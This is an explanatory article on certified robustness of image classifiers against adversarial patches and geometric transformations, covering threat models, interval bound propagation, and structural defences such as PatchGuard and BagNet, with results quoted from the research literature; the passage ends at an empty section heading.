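# Certified robustness to adversarial patches and geometric transformations through network architecture

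## What is certified, and against which changes to the input?

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a machine-learning model will give the right output even after someone alters its input, provided the alteration belongs to a stated set. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, and most of that research deals with faint noise across the whole picture. An adversarial patch instead changes one contiguous region, whose pixels an attacker sets freely, for instance by sticking a printed square on a road sign. A geometric transformation rotates, shifts or scales the whole picture, and it can happen without an attacker, for example when the camera is tilted.

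Some methods guard against such changes through the classifier's architecture, using masks, votes over partial images, layers with a built-in symmetry, or internal features that each depend on only a small area of the image. A guarantee of this kind is a structural certificate. A bound-based certificate instead comes from computing limits on the network's internal values over every allowed input.

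### Attacks at test time

A classifier receives a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes), as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The network uses these to compute many intermediate numbers, called features, and then one score per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit.

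A test-time attack changes only the input image, not the trained network. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem called poisoning. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier to mount and so harder to stop.

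Ordinary networks do badly against both patches and geometric transformations. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a standard ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and it misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. With the worst combination for each picture, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

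Testing a defence by attacking it can make it look more robust than it is, as an experiment by Engstrom and colleagues shows. They trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, the standard remedy, and then attacked it by repeatedly adjusting the angle and shift along the gradient to increase the network's error. Accuracy was 66% both before and under the attack. But when they tried 775 evenly spaced combinations of angle and shift, accuracy dropped to 33%. The error, as a function of angle and shift, has many low peaks, and the gradient attack gets stuck on one of them.

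Patch defences have a similar history. Some early ones tried to find and remove the patch, or to smooth the suspicious region. Xiang and colleagues describe these as heuristics that are not robust against a strong adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the patch around it. More generally, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) argue in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that testing a defence can show at most that a specific attack failed.

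Even when an attacker can change only an angle, testing more values cannot prove that a classifier is robust. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who sweeps from 0° to 90° in a million steps and fails at both 30° and 30.00009°. Some angle in between might still fool the classifier. Ruling that out requires an argument that covers all the angles at once.

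### Why a distance ball fits neither threat

Such an argument has to start from a threat model, the exact set of changes to an input that an attacker may make. The customary choice is the ℓp ball. Write the original picture x and an altered picture z as lists of numbers, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the differences between them. The ℓp norm of the difference is

‖z − x‖ₚ = (|d₁|ᵖ + |d₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

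and the ℓp ball of radius ε around x contains every z for which this is at most ε. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the single largest change to any number, and ℓ₀ (a norm only by courtesy) counts how many pixels have changed at all. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used these three distances while conceding that none of them perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

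The convention has a sensible basis, because two pictures at a small enough ℓp distance look alike. But two pictures can also look alike and be far apart in ℓp distance, as Engstrom and colleagues stress and as Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*.

A 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or 2%, but it can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. An ℓ∞ ball that allows this needs radius 1 and so contains every possible picture, which means that only a classifier that gives every picture the same label could be certified. In ℓ₂ terms, turning a black area of this size white is a distance of √3072, about 55. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues point out that an ℓ₂ radius of 1 lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255. On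 a 32 × 32 patch, that is a barely visible tint. Their ImageNet classifiers kept a guarantee on 37% of test pictures at radius 1 and on 12% at radius 3.

The ℓ₀ ball includes many changes that no patch can make. It limits the number of altered pixels, which seems to suit patches better, but it allows 1,024 altered pixels to be anywhere in the image, and a proof would have to cover every such arrangement.

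A small rotation is nearly the opposite case, because almost every pixel takes its value from somewhere else. When the picture turns by an angle θ, a pixel at distance ρ from the centre moves by 2ρ·sin(θ/2). At 3° this is about 6 pixels at the middle of an edge and 8 in a corner, and only the pixels within 19 of the centre, around 2% of the total, move by less than one. This hardly matters in an area of sky, but along a sharp outline it can turn dark into light. If the root-mean-square change were just 5% of the scale, the ℓ₂ distance would be 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19, which is six times the largest radius in the figures above. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) also plots large distances for small shifts of a handwritten digit, though a person would call the pictures almost identical.

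Enlarging the ball to a radius of 19 would include the rotation, but the proof would then have to cover the whole ball, which extends in all 150,528 dimensions of the input space. The rotations between −3° and 3° form only a single curve in that space.

### The two threat models in symbols

The remedy is to describe each threat directly. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the patch attacker's options as a set, here P(x):

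P(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r ∈ R, x′ ∈ X }

The region r is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the picture, with 0 inside the patch and 1 outside it. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, R is the collection of regions the patch may occupy, and X is the set of all pictures. The term r ⊙ x keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the other term fills the patch with x′, which the attacker chooses without restriction.

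For a 32 × 32 square anywhere on a 224 × 224 picture, R has 193 × 193 = 37,249 members. If each colour value has 256 levels, each position allows 256³⁰⁷² fillings, a number with about 7,400 digits, so they cannot be checked one by one. The attacker knows the defence and the network's weights, and may put the patch on top of the object. The defender assumes an upper limit on the patch's size. Since the attacker may leave any pixels in the square unchanged, P(x) also contains the unaltered picture and every picture made with a smaller patch of any shape that fits inside the square.

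For geometric changes Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use a function φ(x, α) that transforms the picture x according to a parameter α, and let the attacker pick any α from a set S:

G(x) = { φ(x, α) : α ∈ S }

For rotation by up to 30° either way, α is the angle and S is the interval from −30 to 30. Combined threats need more parameters. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), for example, combines a rotation within ±γ, a scaling factor within 1 ± λ, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so α has four components.

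Defining φ involves implementation choices that are part of the threat model. A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on the grid, so the software interpolates between neighbouring values, and it must also fill the empty corners. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with black corners and evaluated them with mirrored ones, or the reverse, accuracy dropped significantly. A guarantee for one version of φ therefore does not automatically hold for another.

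The two sets call for different defences. The patch attacker can choose thousands of values but leaves 98% of the picture unchanged, so a designer can try to confine the damage. Whether this works depends on the receptive field of each feature, which is the part of the input that can influence it. Xiang and colleagues note that each of the final local features in ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels. That is larger than the whole picture, so a small patch can influence most of these features, though its influence is much weaker far from the centre of the field. The geometric attacker controls only a handful of values but changes almost the whole picture, so the defence can't rely on an unaltered region. But every allowed change follows a known rule, which a designer can exploit by using equivariant layers, whose output transforms in step with their input.

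### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate for a picture x with true label y is a proof that the defended model D stays correct on every input in the threat model, meaning that D(z) = y for every z in P(x), or in G(x). This requires the logit of the correct class to stay above every other logit for every such z.

Some papers instead define a certificate as a proof of constancy, meaning that the prediction does not change, whether or not it is correct. Under this definition, a classifier that labels everything "dog" has a valid certificate for every picture. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the defended model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) still uses the constancy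 definition, and separately reports the fraction of certified samples that are correct.

Xiang and colleagues, in *PatchCleanser*, reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The system classifies at least 62.1% of the test images correctly, whatever the patch contains and wherever the attacker places it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any attack in the threat model. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered image is also an allowed input.

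Accuracy under the worst allowed change may well be higher than certified accuracy. A certification method must be sound, meaning that it never certifies a vulnerable input, but it need not be complete, meaning that it certifies every safe one. Cohen and colleagues call sound but incomplete methods conservative, since they may fail to certify a picture even when no harmful change exists. Accuracy measured under real attacks can instead be too high, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Accuracy under the worst allowed change therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best attack tried, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also points out.

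Certified accuracy describes a test set because computing it requires labels. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the result for an individual picture in the wild; the 62.1% estimates how the system would perform on such pictures. Their certificate is for recovery, meaning that the system returns the right label under attack. Detection is a weaker type of certificate that allows the system to raise an alarm instead.

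Certificates also differ in whether they involve chance. The architectural certificates are deterministic, because if a finite check on a labelled image succeeds, the conclusion is certain. Interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper bounds on each activation from layer to layer, is also deterministic.

Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee. The version by Cohen and colleagues adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the picture many times and returns the label the classifier outputs most often. If the top label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ₂ radius of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The procedure has to estimate these probabilities, because they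 cannot be computed exactly for a large network. In their experiments it used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a chance of at most 0.1% that the reported radius was wrong. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per picture and gave 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The method's main advantage is that it works with any network architecture, but its guarantee covers only an ℓ₂ ball around the picture. Li and colleagues extended it to rotation by smoothing the picture at many sampled angles and proving that every angle in between gives a picture close enough to one of the samples for the guarantee to hold. They reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within ±30°.

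## Why not bound every activation in the network?

The first certificate against adversarial patches came from bounding every activation in the network. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*) took this approach after breaking two defences that had seemed to work.

Digital Watermarking and Local Gradient Smoothing both clean the picture before an ordinary network classifies it. Digital Watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, masks out dense clusters of pixels that have an unusually strong influence on the network's error. Local Gradient Smoothing, which Muzammal Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2019, dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because patches tend to be full of sharp edges. Chiang and colleagues first ran an attack that ignored the cleaning step, with a 42 × 42 patch in a corner of ImageNet pictures. Under this attack,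 accuracy was 56% with Digital Watermarking and 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing.

They then gave the attack access to the cleaning step. The masking in Digital Watermarking has no usable gradient, so the attack used the standard trick of computing gradients as if masking left the picture unchanged. Accuracy fell to 13% and 14%. With a 60 × 60 patch it fell to 5% and 3%, even though the attacker could still place the patch only in the corners.

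### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from one fixed patch location. Every pixel inside the patch gets the interval [0, 1], and every pixel outside gets an interval that contains only its own value. Each layer then computes output intervals from its input intervals.

A linear layer, which may be a convolution, multiplies its inputs z by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. Write each input interval as a centre c and a radius r, half its width. The output intervals have

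c′ = W·c + b

r′ = |W|·r

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The rule for a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, is simpler: an interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

At the output, the test computes the margin against each rival class as the lower limit of the correct logit minus the upper limit of the rival's logit. If this margin is positive for every rival, nothing the attacker puts in the patch at that location can change the prediction. Chiang and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the last layer with the subtraction, so that they bound the difference between the two logits directly.

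The calculation must be repeated for every possible patch location, and certification depends on the smallest margin. An n × n patch has (m − n + 1)² possible locations on an m × m image. On the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a 2 × 2 patch has 961 possible locations and a 5 × 5 patch has 784.

### Training for narrow intervals

The intervals are usually too wide to certify an ordinary network, so the network must be trained to keep them narrow. Chiang and colleagues replace the logits in the usual training loss with the worst-case margins. They start with zero-width intervals and widen them gradually, because training is otherwise unstable.

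Bounding every patch location for every training image is slow. For the 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, it took 45.8 GPU-hours on average over three small networks, which reached 22.0% certified accuracy. Bounding ten random locations per image took 0.8 GPU-hours and reached 18.6%. A guided variant, which trains a second network to predict the locations with the worst margins, took 3.7 GPU-hours and reached 18.8%. Neither shortcut weakens the certificate, because the procedure still checks every location at test time.

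The time saved made it practical to train a larger network with 17 million parameters, which would have needed about 15 days of training on all locations. This network reached 65.8% clean and 51.9% certified accuracy for a 2 × 2 patch (0.4% of the pixels), and 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy for a 5 × 5 patch (2.4%). Xiang and colleagues quote the last figure as 30.8%, but it is 30.3% in the original tables.

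The architecture reaches about 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with normal training, so most of the accuracy loss comes from certified training rather than loose bounds at test time. Against a 5 × 5 patch, a smaller network had 33.9% clean accuracy, 29.1% accuracy under attack and 24.9% certified accuracy, so perfect bounds could have raised certified accuracy by at most about four points.

Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues later listed it as computationally infeasible on both ImageNet and ImageNette, its ten-class subset. The method does run on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, so the obstacle is the size of the images and networks, not the number of classes.

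### A worked example

A toy network shows where the width comes from. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, all equal to 1 on the clean picture, and the attacker may set any one of them to anything between 0 and 1. The first dense layer computes

h₁ = 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃

h₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 1

and the second computes the margin of the correct class, m = h₁ − h₂. On the clean picture m = 9 − 7 = 2.

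Suppose the attacker controls x₁, whose interval has width 1. Then h₁ lies between 6 and 9 and h₂ lies between 5 and 7. The ReLUs change nothing because both are positive. The interval rule therefore bounds the margin between 6 − 7 = −1 and 9 − 5 = 4. The width has grown from 1 to 5, and there is no certificate because the lower bound is negative.

But the network is safe, because substituting the first layer into the second gives m = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1, which is at least 1 whatever the attacker does. The interval rule combined the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1. It keeps a separate range for each activation, so it doesn't capture that both rise with x₁.

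An alternative to the dense network is three separate classifiers, each of which sees one input and votes for the correct class if that input is above 0.5. The clean vote is 3 to 0. The attacker can change only one classifier's vote, so the worst outcome is 2 to 1 and the prediction is still correct. This argument covers all three positions the attacker could choose, and it would still hold if each classifier were a huge network with unexamined weights. PatchGuard, a 2020 defence, similarly relies on confining a patch's influence.

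This argument works only if the clean vote has a wide enough margin. If the vote had been 2 to 1, the attacker could have reversed it. A classifier that sees a third of the input will also be wrong more often than one that sees all of it.

In real networks, the widening gets worse with size. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the exact width of the output range divided by the width that IBP gives. The toy network has a tightness of 1/5. For linear networks with random initial weights, the paper proves that tightness falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with depth.

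Training with IBP raises the tightness again, but it can lower accuracy. Mao and colleagues show that a two-layer linear network has exact intervals only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden units contribute with the same sign. The toy network breaks this condition, because x₁ contributes +3 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. If the layers combine into a 10 × 10 matrix without zeros, only 19 of its 100 signs can be chosen freely while keeping the intervals exact. This constraint greatly reduces the range of functions the network can represent, which fits the accuracy that Chiang and colleagues lost.

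### Tighter bounds since 2020

IBP is still used for training, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) is a recent paper on it. Newer verification methods keep track of some of the dependence that intervals lose. A linear relaxation, for instance, bounds each activation by linear functions of the input instead of by two numbers. In the toy network it would recover m = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1 and certify the picture. The extra precision takes more computing time, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) still describes balancing tight bounds with scalability as a challenge.

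*FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) uses linear relaxation to certify networks against an attacker who may change a few pixels anywhere in the image. Where the bound is too loose, the method splits the possible pixel choices into smaller sets and bounds each one separately. A certificate for any four pixels also covers every 2 × 2 patch. Among images for which no successful attack was already known, the method verified 98.8% at four pixels and 86.6% at five.

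Those pictures are 28 × 28 greyscale digits and clothes, and most of the networks have at most a few thousand neurons. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Deng and colleagues tried only ten pictures and three pixels, compared with the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 patch on an ImageNet picture. They verified four of the five remaining candidates, at an average of 302 seconds each on a server with four high-end GPUs.

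Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, avoid going through the locations one by one. They divide the picture into fixed groups of four pixels, let the attacker change k of the groups, and treat the choice of groups as another unknown in an optimization problem. Because solving this exactly is slow, they require only that the sizes of the changes in all groups add up to at most k times the limit for one group. On networks small enough to compare with the exact solution, this looser condition raised the worst-case score by 0.34% on average and took under 3% of the time.

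Nakagawa and colleagues report verifying 91% of 100 handwritten digits on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, against at most 70% for older methods. With ordinary training and three layers of 100 units, their method verified 69%, while two of the older ones verified 84%. The threat they tested is much weaker than the patches in this report. The attacker could change one group of pixels by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.1, while turning four black pixels white is a distance of 2. The test also considered only one wrong label per picture. Because the groups are fixed, a 2 × 2 patch that straddles their borders can touch four of them, so a certificate for k = 1 does not cover it. Nakagawa and colleagues leave larger pictures and modern architectures to future work.

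Vision transformers, which cut a picture into tiles and let every tile exchange information with every other, are even further from being verified this way. *LipShiFT* (2025) notes that formal verification rarely deals with transformers and struggles with large architectures. It instead proposes a transformer with a proven limit on how fast the output can change with the input, which suits small ℓ₂ distances but not patches. The transformer benchmark in the verifiers' yearly contest consists of two models, with two and three layers, and the perturbation is ℓ∞ noise, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark and deliberately made the models shallow and narrow. By comparison, the ViT-B model that Xiang and colleagues certified against patches on ImageNet has twelve layers.

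### How the two kinds of certificate compare

| | Structural | Bound-based |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof needs | A limit on what the patch can reach, or correct answers on masked pictures | All the weights, and a bounding rule for every type of layer |
| Training | Ordinary training, in some cases from pretrained weights | Usually special training that keeps the bounds narrow and lowers clean accuracy |
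| Answering one picture | From a single pass to thousands of passes | One ordinary pass |
| Largest patch results above | ImageNet, 224 × 224 | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 |
| Threats | Regions with any content; geometric changes if the layers have the matching symmetry | Any set of inputs that bounds can enclose |

One advantage of bound-based certification is speed. In use, the network runs exactly as it would without a certificate, because all the extra work happens beforehand on labelled pictures. Xiang and colleagues timed several structural defences on ImageNet at between 12 milliseconds and almost 5 seconds per picture, with 0.67 seconds for the most accurate version of their own.

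Bounding every activation also works against a wider range of threats. Chiang and colleagues adapted their method to ten free pixels anywhere in the image by changing only the rule for the first layer, and certified 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images with a small fully connected network. They also tested networks trained on square patches against other shapes with the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 29.0% for a 25-pixel line, close to the 30.3% for the square. On handwritten digits, it was 32.4% for the line and 59.7% for the square.

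Bounds can also use limits on what the attacker puts in the patch. A structural certificate usually assumes the patch can contain anything, so it gains nothing if the attacker can only brighten pixels. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), which calls patch certification intractable for existing methods, gives an example of a triangular sunbeam on a stop sign, where each affected pixel can range from its actual value up to white. The program searches for regions of inputs on which the network is provably right, and its target in this example was 90% of the volume of possible inputs. That is less than a certificate as defined here, since an attacker would look for the other 10%. Verifiers for rotation and scaling are also bound-based.

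Structural certificates achieve much higher accuracy than IBP against ordinary patches. For the 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues report 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy with a vision transformer, against 47.8% and 30.3% for IBP. Part of the gap arises because only the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison is still fair, because a certificate that works with any classifier can use the best one available, while IBP needs a network trained to keep its intervals narrow.

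Building the certificate into the architecture does not guarantee a good result, though. Clipped BagNet, an early defence that scores small regions separately and caps each one's contribution, kept 84.2% clean accuracy in the same comparison. But its certified accuracy against the 5 × 5 patch was 9.3%, less than a third of IBP's.

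## How do small receptive fields limit an adversarial patch?

A classifier can resist any patch if the patch affects only a few of its features and those few cannot outweigh the rest. ResNet-50 meets neither condition, so a patch covering 3% of the image almost always makes it misclassify. In the PatchGuard paper, Xiang and colleagues analyzed the attacked network to find out how this happens.

### Why the patch wins in ResNet-50

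For a 224 × 224 image, ResNet-50 ends with a 7 × 7 grid of local features. The network averages them and turns the average into class logits with one linear layer. Because both steps are linear, applying the linear layer to each feature first and then averaging the resulting local logits gives the same class logits. The local logits measure how much each location in the grid contributes to each class.

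Xiang and colleagues tried five random patch positions per picture, optimized the patch's content for 500 gradient steps at each, and kept the best result. On ImageNet, 59.9% of the local predictions were wrong on unaltered pictures and 84.4% were wrong under attack. The patch therefore made about a quarter of the local predictions wrong, but changed nearly all the final predictions.

Part of the damage comes from receptive fields so large that the patch lies inside most of them. The rest comes from averaging the local logits. The attacked images had extremely large local logits for the wrong class, and an average doesn't limit how much a single logit can contribute, so one local logit of 10,000 outweighs 48 moderate ones.

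PatchGuard uses small receptive fields to limit how many features the patch can reach, and secure aggregation to combine the local features so that a limited number of corrupted ones cannot decide the output.

### BagNet and the window formula

Each output of a 3 × 3 convolution depends on a 3 × 3 block of its input. After two such convolutions in a row, each output depends on a 5 × 5 block, and this receptive field keeps growing as more are added. A 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Brendel and Bethge (2019) used this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* to build BagNet, a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 kernels replaced by 1 × 1 kernels. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 have receptive fields of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 and 33 × 33 pixels.

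Brendel and Bethge designed BagNets so that people could trace a network's decisions to parts of the image, not to defend against patches. They modelled the networks on older bag-of-features classifiers, which count local visual patterns and ignore their positions. BagNet-17 had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%.

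BagNets make the mistakes one would expect from a network that classifies images from small patches. BagNet-33 labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber had apple-like edges. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs. And because a BagNet adds up the evidence from its patches regardless of their arrangement, a picture of five loose wheels would score higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

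With such small fields, the number of features within a patch's reach follows from three lengths along each axis: the patch size p, the field size r, and the stride s, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring fields. A field overlaps the patch if its first pixel falls within a certain run of p + r − 1 positions. Only one position in every s is the start of a field, so the patch reaches at most

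w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features along that axis, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 for BagNet-17, whose stride is 8. The patch can therefore touch at most a 6 × 6 block, or 36 of the network's 26 × 26 = 676 features, wherever it lies and whatever it shows. For ResNet-50, with its field of 483 and stride of 32, the formula gives 17, but the grid is only 7 wide. A patch of any size can reach every feature.

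An ensemble can also have small receptive fields. In de-randomized smoothing, an ordinary classifier labels many small pieces of the image one at a time, while BagNet computes all its local features in a single forward pass.

### Capping each feature

BagNet alone has no guarantee, because it still averages, and 36 features with enormous logits can outweigh the other 640. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, limited the size of each contribution. By the PatchGuard paper's account, their defence passes every local logit u through the function

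tanh(0.05·u − 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes −0.76, a logit of 40 becomes 0.76, and a logit of a million becomes 1.

If the patch reaches k features, it can at worst push the correct class to −1 and a rival to 1 at each, which takes 2k off the correct class's lead in total. The certificate therefore requires the correct class to lead every rival by more than 2k over the features the patch cannot reach. For a 32-pixel patch on BagNet-17, k is 36, so the lead must exceed 72. A feature with a logit of 40 for the correct class and 0 for the rival adds 1.52 to the lead, so 48 such features would be enough if the other features outside the patch's reach added nothing to the lead.

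Few pictures have a large enough margin to be certified. Clipped BagNet certified 7.1% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 56.5% for undefended BagNet-17. Xiang and colleagues found on the ten-class ImageNette that clipping reduces accuracy more when receptive fields are small. When they limited local logits to between 0 and 5, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%, but BagNet-17's fell from 95.9% to 87.9% and BagNet-9's from 92.5% to 73.8%. Their explanation is that few small regions are recognisable on their own, so those that are need large logits to outweigh the others.

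### Removing the suspicious window

PatchGuard's own aggregation, robust masking, uses a fact that clipping ignores: the features within a patch's reach all lie in one block. For each class separately, it

1. sets every negative local logit to zero;
2. slides a window of the size given by the formula over the grid and finds the position with the most evidence for the class, meaning the largest sum of logits;
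3. removes the features in that window if their share of the class's total evidence exceeds a threshold T;
4. adds up whatever is left to get the class's score.

The prediction is the class with the highest score. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the 6 × 6 window has 21 × 21 = 441 positions. The default T is 0, so every class loses its strongest window even in an unattacked image. Without step 1, a patch could give the correct class very negative logits, which a search for high evidence would miss.

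To make a wrong class win, the patch has to concentrate evidence for that class inside its own window, which makes the window easy to find.

The proof bounds a class's final score. Let t be the evidence for the class outside the patch's window, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence inside it, which the attacker chooses. If the mask removes an amount e′, the score is t + e − e′. There are four cases:

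- **The mask hits the patch's window exactly.** Then e′ = e and the score is t.
- **The mask falls somewhere else entirely.** The search picks the window with the most evidence, so e′ is at least e and the score is at most t.
- **The mask overlaps part of the patch's window.** Some of the attacker's evidence survives, but the mask also removes genuine evidence next to it. If the survivors were worth more than the genuine evidence lost, the search would have picked the patch's window instead. The score is again at most t.
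- **No window passes the threshold.** Nothing is removed, but the patch's window must hold a share e/(t + e) of no more than T. Rearranging gives e ≤ tT/(1 − T), so the score is at most t/(1 − T).

The score of any class therefore never exceeds t/(1 − T). When T = 0, this bound is t, so a patch cannot raise a wrong class's score above the evidence for that class in the rest of the image.

The certification test applies this bound to a labelled, unaltered picture. For each of the 441 windows, it assumes the patch is there and gives each wrong class its upper limit, t/(1 − T). The correct class's lower limit is the evidence left after deleting all its evidence in that window and then running the masking step, which usually removes a second window. The picture is certified if, for every window, no wrong class's upper limit exceeds the correct class's lower limit. The test runs the network only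 once, and the remaining steps are additions.

For example, suppose a patch can reach any two neighbouring features in a row of eight, and each feature gives 4 points to the correct class and 2 to a rival. The totals without a patch are 32 and 16. If the classifier simply adds up the points, a patch can change two features to give 0 points each to the correct class and 7 each to the rival, and the rival wins by 26 to 24. With robust masking and T = 0, the rival can get at most 12 points, its total from the six untouched features. The correct class keeps at least 16 after losing two features to the patch and two to the mask, so the image is certified.

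Raising T to 0.3 lifts the rival's limit to 12/0.7, or about 17.1, which exceeds the correct class's 16 points, so the certificate is lost. A patch can then change the prediction by giving the rival 2.5 points in each of the two features it affects. Those features hold 5/17 of the rival's total, just under the threshold, so the rival keeps all 17 points and beats the correct class.

### What affects PatchGuard's accuracy

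Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold T on ImageNette, using BagNet-17 and a 2% patch. With T = 0, where the defence always removes a window, clean accuracy was 95.0% and certified accuracy 86.7%. At T = 0.6, clean accuracy was 95.5% but certified accuracy fell to 38.7%, and at T = 0.8 it was 6.2%. At T = 1 the defence never removes a window and certifies nothing. Always removing a window lowers clean accuracy by only half a percentage point because BagNet-17 rarely depends on any one window. Its accuracy was 95.9% with all its features and 95.8% with a 6 × 6 window missing, averaged over all window positions.

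A larger receptive field lets each feature use more of the image, but it also lets the patch affect more features. For a 32-pixel patch, the formula gives 25 affected features for BagNet-9, 36 for BagNet-17 and 64 for BagNet-33, or about 3%, 5% and 11% of their grids.

| Field size | ImageNette, 2% patch: clean | ImageNette, 2% patch: certified | CIFAR-10, 6.2% patch: clean | CIFAR-10, 6.2% patch: certified |
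|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 91.8% | 82.8% | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| 17 × 17 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 26.8% |
| 33 × 33 | 96.3% | 86.0% | 87.9% | 20.6% |

On ImageNette, the middle field size is best by a narrow margin. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger patch of 8 × 8 pixels, the smallest is best by a wide margin. The CIFAR-10 images are enlarged sixfold before they enter the network, so the patch becomes 48 pixels wide and affects about a quarter of BagNet-33's features but only 9% of BagNet-9's. The best field size therefore depends on the patch the defender expects.

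Much of PatchGuard's advantage comes from training. After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues train the BagNet for another 20 rounds with the 6 × 6 window of strongest evidence for the correct class blanked out, so that the network learns to classify without it. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, this raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same (54.4% and 54.6%). Even without the extra training, robust masking's certified accuracy was almost twice Clipped BagNet's 7.1%, so the aggregation and the training each roughly doubled certified accuracy.

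The defender has to choose the window size before knowing the patch size, but choosing too large a window does little harm. With a window sized for a 3% patch, PatchGuard certified 87.1% of ImageNette pictures against a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% when the window fitted exactly. The 87.1% figure relies on a tighter bound. When a mask larger than the patch's window covers the patch, it also removes some genuine evidence for the wrong class, so the wrong class's limit drops below t.

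Handling rectangular patches requires only a separate window length for each axis. Xiang and colleagues tested patches of about 2,300 pixels on ImageNet, with shapes from 16 × 144 to 144 × 16. Certified accuracy ranged from 11.7% to 15.3%, with 14.2% for the square, so a patch's area matters more than its shape.

The defence fails when the patch is large enough. PatchGuard still certified 50.7% of ImageNette against a 96 × 96 patch, which can cover the whole object in many pictures. A 192 × 192 patch, however, gives a window of (192 + 17 − 1)/8 = 26, which is the entire grid, so the defence is no better than guessing.

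### Training for the certificate

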